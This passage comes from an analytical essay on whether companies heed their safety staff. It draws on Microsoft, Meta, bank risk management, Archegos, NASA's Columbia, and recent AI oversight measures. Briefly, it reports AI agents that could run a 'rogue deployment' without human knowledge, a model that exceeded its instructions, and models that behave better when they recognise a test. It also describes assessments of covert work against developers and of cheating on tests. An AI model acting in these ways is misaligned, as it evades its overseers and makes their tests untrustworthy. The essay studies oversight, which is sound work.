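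Microsoft replied that it was still committed to responsible AI and had increased its investment in the work, including in the central office. That office was still operating in 2026.

Microsoft's record of keeping safety staff through a reorganisation is therefore mixed. It kept the people who wrote rules and judged the hardest cases, but lost a team that had helped designers before their choices became hard to change. Former members told Platformer that losing the team left a gap between the company's principles and its products.

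A dispute over Microsoft's image generator gives some idea of what that team could achieve. The team warned that the tool could damage artists' livelihoods by copying their styles, and suggested measures such as blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees said Microsoft began testing the tool in some countries without adopting those suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made smaller changes than the team had asked for.

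### Meta's automated reviews

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others joined the group that runs the company's AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that these employees would still support that work across the company.

In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. Product teams had generally needed approval from human reviewers before launching a change. Under the new system, a team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision that listed the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated issues. According to the documents, Meta was also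 considering automation in more sensitive areas, such as AI safety and risks to young people.

Automation could spare safety staff from reading hundreds of forms about changes to button colours, giving them more time to spend on a chatbot for teenagers. Microsoft automatically sorts products for the same reason.

The people who want to launch a product change also fill in the questionnaire that determines whether a person reviews it. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 product changes in a year, of which 50 pose serious risks. It automates 900 reviews and gives the other 100 to people. If product teams describe 40 of the risky changes accurately, those 40 reach a human reviewer. The other 10 look routine, so the automated system approves them within seconds, and even excellent reviewers never learn about them.

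A company could find out how often this happens by having people recheck a random sample of the automatic approvals. The reports about Meta date from 2023 and 2025, so they can't show how many serious cases its system has missed since then.

### Central teams and embedded reviewers

When a company splits up a central safety team, executives often say the staff will have more influence inside the product teams. Interviews by Ali and colleagues and by Ahlawat and colleagues give this some support, since ethics staff did better when they had early contact and good relationships with product teams. Both are easier for a reviewer who sits with the engineers.

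Critics worry that a reviewer embedded in a product team who wants to stop a launch may have to ask her own boss to miss his deadline, when he may also decide her pay. Other embedded reviewers might share her concern, but they work for different managers and may not know about each other's cases. A central team can notice when several products have the same fault, and its members can refuse a request without defying their own boss.

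The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. Embedding probably raises a reviewer's influence over early design choices, when her advice is easy to follow, and lowers it over late, expensive ones. If a company splits up a central team that could hold back a launch, it gives up a power that friendly relationships with engineers can't easily replace. But embedding the team's members may be an improvement if executives routinely overrode it.

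Microsoft now tries to get both benefits by combining champions in product groups with a central office for sensitive cases. The weakness is that a champion who reports to a product manager may hesitate to refer that manager's launch to the office, even though champions know the most about the product's faults. A company could reduce this problem by letting champions refer cases without their manager's permission and giving the central office a say in their promotions.

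## What do banking and spaceflight show about risk staff who are not heard?

Banking and spaceflight have better records than AI companies of how executives respond to warnings. Both have long had risk functions, which assess and limit the risks that other units take. Banks have to report their losses, and nobody can hide the loss of a spacecraft. After the worst failures, investigators have also read messages that staff wrote before they knew the outcome.

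### Did banks with stronger risk staff lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They wanted to know whether banks whose risk managers had more standing took fewer dangerous risks. They couldn't observe standing directly, so they built a yearly index from six facts, mostly taken from public filings:

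- whether the bank had a chief risk officer for the whole group
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They used principal component analysis to combine the six into one number, with weights chosen so that it captures as much of their variation as possible. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7 per cent.

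Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, an index one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) was associated with 5 to 13 per cent lower tail risk the next year. At the average bank, that would mean a fall of 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on a very bad day, instead of 4.7 per cent.

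The result for the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis was weaker. Banks with stronger risk functions seemed to hold fewer of them, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for a more flexible relationship between holdings and bank size. The study therefore can't show that risk managers kept their banks out of those securities.

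Cautious banks might also choose strong risk managers. A chief executive who dislikes risk may both avoid dangerous loans and pay the chief risk officer well, so a strong risk officer would be a result of the bank's caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli first addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in culture. Tail risk was still lower after years in which the index was higher.

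But a bank's attitude to risk can change. They therefore took the average rise in the indexes of other banks of a similar size between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in American banking law, and used it to predict each bank's own index in later years. They reasoned that a change in one bank's attitude couldn't have caused its peers to promote their risk officers. A higher predicted index still went with lower tail risk.

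This test is good but not decisive, because regulators may have pressed all banks of a certain size to promote their risk officers and to take fewer risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, and they think both explanations matter in practice.

They also found that culture was slow to change. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen them any more than the others did.

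The index measures rank, pay and the board's attention, but not whether anyone followed a risk officer's advice. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40 per cent in 1994, so having one no longer distinguished the banks. Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, and found that lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better oversight. A well-paid risk officer may achieve little if no director understands the warnings.

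### The firms that acted in time

In November 2007, bank supervisors from five countries questioned senior managers at eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compares those firms.

At some firms, managers told top executives they were worried about risky assets as early as the summer of 2006. This gave the executives up to a year to sell those assets or insure against losses while it was still cheap to do so. At other firms, senior managers didn't discuss the danger until 2007, when it was becoming too difficult to do much about it, and some firms recognized the risks but accepted them.

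Caution cost fairly little in 2006, but leaders who acted then still gave up some business. Some firms stayed out of profitable lines of business altogether, and others cut back their lending to heavily indebted companies as the terms got worse, while competitors carried on. This is some of the best evidence that executives can act on a warning before a disaster forces them to.

The supervisors found that at the firms that did badly, risk managers had less contact with the people running the business, and layers of management sometimes delayed or distorted their information. Some of the better firms removed layers during the crisis so that senior managers could hear bad news directly. The supervisors did not find that risk managers' independence set the successful firms apart, and nobody cited it as a problem at any of the firms they visited.

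This fits reasonably well with Ellul and Yerramilli's results. Their index measures risk managers' seniority rather than how far they sit from the traders, and a senior risk officer is more likely to be present when executives discuss the business. The supervisors likewise thought that risk staff needed authority as well as independence.

Their comparison has limits. They finished it in March 2008, six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and they did not name the firms. They also judged how well each firm was run after learning which ones had lost money, so they could have described the discussions at a successful firm as "robust" and those at an unsuccessful one as inadequate even if the two had sounded much alike.

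### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had risk officers, committees and written limits, but it lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. The bank's directors hired a law firm to find out why. The investigators conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

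Credit Suisse paid for this inquiry. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, points out that the inquiry largely supported the bank's first response. But British and American regulators also sharply criticized how the bank had run the business.

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos if the shares rose and Archegos paid the bank if they fell. Archegos also had to leave a deposit, or margin, to protect the bank in case Archegos couldn't pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, saying another bank required less, and Credit Suisse cut the rate from an average of 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent. This reduced the bank's protection on a new $100 million position from $20 million to $7.5 million. The deposit also did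 not increase if the position grew.

Two risk groups watched such clients. One was part of the business, while the other, the credit risk group, was independent of it and set the limits. When the head of the first group died in February 2020, the business gave the job to a sales executive who had looked after Archegos for several years.

The credit risk group used two main limits. One was on "potential exposure", an estimate of the most the bank would lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5 per cent of cases. The other was on the loss in a simulated market crash.

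| Date | Exposure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $203 million (potential exposure) | $20 million | The business said it was comfortable with the existing margins |
| July 2020 | $828 million (simulated crash) | $250 million | Staff discussed tougher margin rules but never introduced them |
| August 2020 | $528 million (potential exposure) | $20 million | The credit risk group objected to new positions at the old margins, but accepted a milder crash test |
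| February 2021 | Above both limits | $20 million and $250 million | The bank raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |

The bank raised the limits just after lowering Archegos's credit rating. Its own guidance capped potential exposure at $10 million for a fund with the new rating.

Staff had some reason to distrust the first measure, because the bank had changed the calculation in January 2020 and some of the new figures were wrong. Breaches had also become so routine that staff saw them every day. In October 2020 internal auditors counted just over 1,000 open breaches in the investment bank's trading business, many of them months old. But the crash test also showed Archegos over its limit. Even the milder version, which simulated a 20 per cent fall in developed markets instead of 30 per cent, put Archegos at nearly twice its limit.

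On 3 September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos warned his supervisor that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left the inside group. "The team is run by a salesperson learning the role," he wrote. His supervisor agreed that the group was not managing Archegos firmly enough.

Senior managers discussed Archegos that same month, on 29 September, at the first meeting of a committee set up to review risky clients. Credit Suisse had just created the committee after losing $214 million on a hedge fund that had brought in less than $7 million in revenue over six years. The head of the inside group told the meeting that business and risk staff had already agreed on what to do about Archegos. The committee, which one member later told the investigators had no "teeth", set no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

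Three days after the meeting, the analyst who had complained about backbone wrote to a British subsidiary on his team's behalf, with two superiors copied in, and asked it to raise its limit for Archegos temporarily from $400 million to $900 million. He stressed that Archegos had always met its margin calls and warned that a sudden increase in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". He may not have believed all of this, but the credit risk group was now making the salesperson's argument, as one would expect of a captured team.

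By February 2021 the analyst was worried that other banks held the same positions for Archegos and might all demand money at once. The credit risk group wanted another $1 billion in margin. The business answered that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The business asked Archegos for $750 million and accepted $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit at the bank.

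That same month, the head of the inside group learned that applying the rules for the rest of Archegos's account to its swaps would require $3 billion more. The investigators found no evidence that he told the credit risk group. He had an analyst design looser rules that would have required about $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored the proposal.

On 8 March the committee heard that Archegos's swap positions were worth about $20 billion, four times as much as the next-largest client's. It decided to move Archegos to the new rules within a couple of weeks, or to ask for $250 million if there was no progress. No one present could later remember where that figure came from. Between 11 and 19 March, with the approval of both risk groups, the bank paid out $2.4 billion that Archegos was entitled to withdraw. Archegos's largest holding began to fall on 22 March, and Archegos defaulted on 26 March.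 The investment bank's chief executive and the whole group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March.

### Why nobody forced the issue

Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin from Archegos at three days' notice. The business side called this a "nuclear" option because Archegos might leave, and Archegos had at least six other banks to go to.

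The bank feared losing Archegos more than the client's revenue justified. The committee's papers for September 2020 listed revenue from Archegos of $9.7 million for the year so far and a possible loss of $921 million in a crash. By the earlier rule (the cost of caution divided by the size of the harm), the threshold for holding back was $9.7 million ÷ $921 million, or about 1 per cent. The bank should therefore have demanded more margin if the chance of such a loss was above about 1 per cent, even if the demand was certain to drive Archegos away. This assumes that the margin would have covered the loss, and counts only the revenue for that period. The papers included the 1 per cent ratio, but nobody seems to have drawn this conclusion from it.

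The bank's organisation also made it easy to leave the decision to someone else. Neither of the two heads of the business thought American swaps were his responsibility, and the traders left credit risk to the inside group. Under the committee's rules, a case went to more senior executives only if members couldn't agree. Members mostly kept politely quiet about clients outside their own area, which had the same effect as deciding to accept the risk.

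After the loss, Credit Suisse removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. The bank dismissed risk staff as well as people from the business. Before the default, losing a large client would have been a more obvious failure than breaching a risk limit, which was just another line in a weekly report.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

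NASA ignored its engineers even though it had no client to lose. A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but they never got any. The foam had made a hole in the wing, hot gas entered through it as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

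The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate times that NASA engineers or managers requested images. It also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" that might have led NASA to discover the damage, according to the excerpt of its account that Spaceflight Now published.

Without pictures, the engineers could not show that the wing was damaged, and managers did not see enough evidence of damage to get the pictures. NASA normally required somebody to show that a shuttle was safe, but the Board found that these engineers had to prove it was unsafe. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead won't help much if managers drop it once the vehicle is flying.

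Managers could have granted the request for pictures even if they disagreed with the engineers. The pictures would not have committed NASA to a repair or a rescue, and a manager who was sure the foam was harmless could have used them to settle the argument. Safety staff who can't get a delay may still do a lot of good by getting a test approved.

NASA also had a safety organisation that could have taken up the engineers' case. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, an inquiry criticised a "silent safety" system that lacked money, people, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much more vigorous system, but found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust one. It described the attitudes of both managers and engineers as overconfident and often bureaucratic.

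Money was part of the problem. The safety office depended for its funding on the shuttle programme it was reviewing. Warwick, reporting on the inquiry for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, noted that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s.

### An independent technical authority

In its *CAIB recommendations* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to create an independent engineering authority. According to Spaceflight Now's summary, this authority should have complete control over technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly despite not meeting a requirement. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

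Under this plan, a programme manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would need permission from an engineer who didn't answer to the programme.

NASA adopted a modified version of the idea, first making its chief engineer the technical authority and later dividing the role among engineering, safety and health officials outside the programmes' chain of command. Shuttles began flying again in July 2005. According to BTW Media, an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations required before that flight. The shuttle on that flight still shed a large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights again to redesign part of the fuel tank.

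NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia, including that one, and lost no more crews. This is weak evidence for the reforms, because NASA would probably have had the same record even if the new authority had achieved nothing. Before the reforms, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1.8 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about 67 per cent (0.982²²).

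Archegos suggests that this kind of reform may not be enough on its own. Credit Suisse's credit risk group was already independent of the business and already controlled the limits, but it raised them. An outside engineer with power over waivers could likewise approve every waiver, especially if colleagues treat a refusal as an attack on the schedule.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies could easily repeat some of these mistakes. If a safety committee refers cases to the board only when its members disagree, the board will see very few cases when members are too polite to disagree openly. A company could instead let any member refer a case. It could also require someone outside the product team to approve any change to a safety limit while a model exceeds that limit, and record who asked for the change.

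AI companies have less reason to listen to their risk staff than Credit Suisse did, because an AI company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Credit Suisse was risking its own money, and its managers still let a client that brought in $16 million a year expose the bank to a loss of billions.

However, AI companies can't copy the banks' methods of checking whether risk staff make a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli had 72 banks, 16 years of data and a financial crisis that tested all the banks at once. Only about a dozen AI developers have published a safety framework. Even if we could perfectly measure how much influence each company's safety staff had, there would be too few companies and recorded losses to compare. As with the shuttle, several years without a catastrophe could mean that the safeguards work or that the company has been lucky.

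AI safety staff also have weaker measurements. A bank can express its exposure to a client in dollars and check the estimate against market prices every day. AI evaluators have no such unit, and at OpenAI they had to use judgement to decide whether Astra was Critical. At Credit Suisse, one flawed change to a calculation gave people a reason to discount a whole year of warnings. AI evaluators change their tests much more often, because the old tests quickly become too easy for new models, so they should expect people to discount their warnings for the same reason.

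Risk management in banking also had more time to become an established profession. Chief risk officers spread through large American banks over about 14 years, and regulators examined their work. Safety staff at AI companies have fewer shared standards to appeal to when an executive says that a finding isn't serious. But a long history doesn't guarantee a profession respect, since NASA had employed safety engineers for decades before it lost the shuttle Columbia.

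Inquiries also give a distorted picture of warnings in general, because they usually follow disasters. Banks don't commission large investigations into clients who exceed their limits for a year and then pay in full. Credit Suisse's auditors counted about a thousand breaches in October 2020, and most did not lead to a loss like Archegos. The investigators could trace how the bank mishandled one correct warning, but they could not determine how many of the other warnings its executives were right to ignore.

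## How can leaders tell which warnings to act on, and what makes them do so?

The leaders of an AI company have to choose which warnings justify a delay, just as Credit Suisse could not have stopped work over each of its thousand open breaches. This is hard even when the safety staff are good at their jobs, because most releases are safe and a careful team will object to many of the safe ones.

### Why a good team can look alarmist

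Suppose a company considers 1,000 releases, and 5 per cent of them would cause serious harm. Its safety team flags 80 per cent of the harmful releases and 20 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 warnings are correct, but a flagged release is still about 13 times as likely to be harmful as one the team let through. An executive who kept count of the warnings would find that about five in six were wrong, and might stop listening.

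Whether to act on these warnings depends on how much loss a delay causes. Suppose each harmful release does 100 units of damage and a delay always prevents it. Without a delay, a flagged release would then do 17.4 units of damage on average. If a delay causes a loss of 5 units, the company should act on every warning, even though most are wrong. If the loss is 25 units, acting on every warning does more harm than good.

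| Policy | Total cost if a delay costs 5 | Total cost if a delay costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Act on every warning | 2,150 | 6,750 |

At the lower price of 5 per delay, the company pays 1,150 for its 230 delays and another 1,000 for the ten harmful releases that the team missed. At the higher price of 25, the delays alone cost 5,750, which is more than the 5,000 that all 50 harmful releases would have cost. An executive could therefore be right to act on a warning in March and to reject an equally good one in September because delays have become more expensive.

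The team can make its advice worth following again by raising fewer false alarms. If it flagged only 10 per cent of safe releases, about 30 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Acting on every warning would then cost 4,375, even with the expensive delay.

The team could also say how worried it is about each release. Suppose it marks 60 of its original 230 warnings as urgent, and 30 of those are correct. If an executive acts only on the urgent ones, delays cost 1,500 and the 20 harmful releases that go ahead cost 2,000. The total of 3,500 is much lower than the cost of ignoring the team or of always doing what it asks.

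### Why a track record is hard to build

These choices would be easier if executives knew how often a team's warnings were correct. They seldom know, because once they act on a warning, they can't find out what would have happened if they had ignored it. If the company fixes the pharmacy chatbot before launch and no child gets an adult dose, nobody can tell whether the fix prevented an accident or was unnecessary.

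Executives can learn how reliable a safety team is by seeing what happens after they ignore its warnings, but only slowly. Ten ignored warnings with no resulting harm are some evidence against the team, but far from proof, though executives will probably conclude that the team is no good. A team whose warnings are correct 17 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of ten harmless releases in a row (0.826¹⁰), compared with about 60 per cent for a team that flags releases at random. Warnings about catastrophes are even harder to judge by results. If a reviewer correctly says that each of ten releases has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, all ten will probably pass without incident and make her look wrong.

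Sensible executives can also make a team's record look worse than it is. In the example above, they act on the urgent warnings and let the other 170 releases go ahead. Only ten of those cause harm, so the team's visible success rate is 6 per cent.

Safety staff can build a better record by writing down forecasts before each decision, including some about small things that somebody can check. The reviewer of the pharmacy chatbot might put a 20 per cent chance on finding more than five wrong doses in its first month. Such forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the reviewer gives ten events a 20 per cent chance each and two of them happen, she scores 0.16. If she had said 80 per cent each time, she would have scored 0.52. However, someone who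 is good at predicting wrong doses may be no better than anyone else at predicting a catastrophe.

Near misses provide more evidence about serious failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. A company that does this regularly can check whether any reviewer had predicted the failure, and how sure she was. But managers can take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work, since nothing terrible happened.

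A company can also keep testing a system it has held back. OpenAI could give GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September, thousands of realistic tasks in a secure environment and count how often it exceeded its instructions. If it rarely did, the researchers who objected were probably too worried. This testing takes computing power that other projects could use, and a secure environment can fail, as OpenAI learned in July. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI tries to track that behaviour during training, according to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

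Better records help only leaders who want to make the right decision for everyone. Executives whose company would pay for only a small part of the damage still have a financial reason to ignore warnings they believe.

### Written reasons and the board

An executive who has to write down why he rejected a warning must say whether he doubts the danger or thinks it doesn't justify a delay. Somebody can check his answer later, and he can't reject the warning just by ignoring it until launch.

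OpenAI has adopted something close to this for training runs. Under guidelines it published on 28 September, a second employee looks for flaws in the safety argument for a run and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk, 卜 reports. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

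This procedure makes disagreement part of somebody's job, so the dissenter doesn't have to be brave. But if every run needs a dissent, people may soon just copy the last one, and the replies may be just as perfunctory. A company's lawyers may also prefer vague wording, because a plaintiff could use a frank objection in court.

The written reasons matter more if the board reads them. Directors can ask an executive questions that a reviewer can't, and they don't depend on the executive for promotion. Ellul and Yerramilli found that American banks with good board oversight tended to have lower risk. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the board's safety committee can read safety arguments, but that access alone doesn't let the people who wrote them call a director.

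California's SB 53 gives directors some information that executives can't withhold. Large developers must give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of the concerns staff report through an internal channel and of the company's responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But a quarterly summary can arrive too late. OpenAI went from its first Critical warning about Astra to a release decision in less than a month, so a concern reported in the first week could have reached the directors after the launch.

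### Who sets the pay

If a product head sets a reviewer's bonus, the reviewer may lose money by delaying the product. A company can remove this pressure by letting the head of safety or a board committee set the reviewer's pay. This is cheap, but there is little evidence that it is enough. In the bank study, a risk officer's relative pay seemed to matter less than the quality of the board's oversight.

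Owning stock can also give reviewers a financial interest in a launch, no matter who sets their salaries. A reviewer who owns $2 million of her employer's stock gains $100,000 if a successful launch raises the price by 5 per cent.

OpenAI has tried changing the incentives of the people who want to go ahead. Its September guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in the leader's performance reviews. In the earlier model of who holds back, such a leader becomes more cautious because they bear a larger share of the harm.

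But a leader whose bonus falls after an incident also has a reason not to find one. The guidelines partly address this by requiring tamper-proof records of what AI agents do during training and internal use. An investigator could use these records to find an incident the leader had not reported. How much any of this influences leaders depends on how much of their pay is at stake, and a small deduction would hardly matter to someone who owns a lot of company stock.

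### Protection for staff who speak up

A reviewer who expects to lose her job over a warning may not give it. To protect such reviewers, SB 53 requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous reports and tell employees about their rights every year. According to Greenberg Traurig, developers must also give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. Someone who sues successfully over a violation can recover legal fees, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. That makes it more realistic for an individual to sue a wealthy employer.

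The monthly updates may be more useful than they sound, because a manager can't easily ignore a complaint that somebody has to report on again in four weeks. Anonymity is less reliable. If only three people ran the test that a complaint describes, their manager can probably guess who complained.

The main gap is in who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety staff who work on extreme risks should qualify, but ordinary engineers may not, even though they are often the first to see a fault.

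An employee must also believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken this law. A reviewer who reports a biased hiring tool would have to rely on other laws.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees illustrates another limit of SB 53's protections. OpenAI publicly accused the three of mishandling information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, who said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee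 who tells one about a danger may have to show that the conversation was part of her job.

Campaigners for whistleblowers wrote the article, and they took the employees' side. But they are right that legal protection for reports does little for someone whose job is talking to outsiders all day. Clear rules about what she may share would probably help her more than the right to sue.

### Outside evaluators

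Executives can't fire an outside evaluator's staff or set their salaries, and an evaluator that publishes its findings makes a warning harder to ignore. But the evaluator has to know what is happening inside the company.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes what evaluators can find with good access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. METR had described a danger closely related to the Hugging Face attack in July, though it had not predicted the attack itself. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the attack, so a well-founded public warning had not been enough to prompt that change.

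Companies can also control what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, could see during an audit.

Three days later Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that companies should get time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor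 or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI began to carry out the promise on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work with the company:

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
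| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for higher scores | Six weeks on site |

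The work by METR and Transluce could help leaders judge how accurate safety tests are. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss half of all deceptive behaviour, executives will know to trust a good result less, but they will have less excuse for dismissing a bad result if the tests are reliable.

The assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably deter employees from contacting Apollo with complaints about their bosses.

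OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The rules on publication seem better than in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. The right should at least prevent OpenAI from presenting a restricted review as a complete one.

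Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. That description is fair, since the research is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, but the work may still make the models safer.

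It is too early to tell whether the assessors will change a decision, because Apollo's four months run until about March 2027. OpenAI can also choose different assessors next time, which gives an organisation that wants to return a reason to soften its criticism.

A law can remove some of that control. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI supported the law. But these audits check whether a company followed the rules, and may not assess whether an executive was right to reject a warning that the rules allowed him to reject.

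### Safety cases

All these measures help people object, whereas a safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies produce them and that governments encourage companies to do so.

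For the pharmacy chatbot, the product team would have to argue, with evidence, that it won't give children adult doses. The team might cite a filter, a test of 10,000 questions about children and a plan to switch the chatbot off if errors appear. A reviewer who thinks the test questions were too easy can hold up the launch by saying that the argument is incomplete, without having to prove that a child will be harmed. At NASA, by contrast, the engineers who worried about Columbia had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

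AI companies have started to move this way. *All the lab's AI safety plans* noted that in 2025, Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with goals of their own and explained how the company had reduced those risks. OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. If staff find a new problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company should activate a plan to pause every affected run.

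OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. Nobody can yet predict what a new model will do when it works alone for a week as confidently as an aircraft engineer can say how much stress a wing will bear.

The people who write a safety case usually want it approved. They know the system best, so they can make a weak argument sound strong, and a tired reviewer may approve a 200-page case because she can't find the flaw. OpenAI's compulsory dissent addresses this problem, as long as the dissenter has enough time and access to test the argument rather than just read it.

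Safety cases are also too burdensome for minor products. In the example at the start, ten harmful releases went ahead because nobody flagged them. Suppose that requiring a safety case for the 770 unflagged releases would stop five of the harmful ones but also hold back 50 safe ones. If each delay is a loss of 5, the 55 delays lose the company 275 and prevent 500 in harm, which is worthwhile if the paperwork takes little work. If each delay is a loss of 25, the total is 1,375 and the company would do better without the rule. But if each harmful release did 1,000 in damage instead of 100, the rule would prevent 5,000 in harm, far more than the delays would lose. Companies should therefore require a full safety case where the possible harm is very large, and rely on ordinary reviews for minor changes such as a new button.

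### What leaders should decide for themselves

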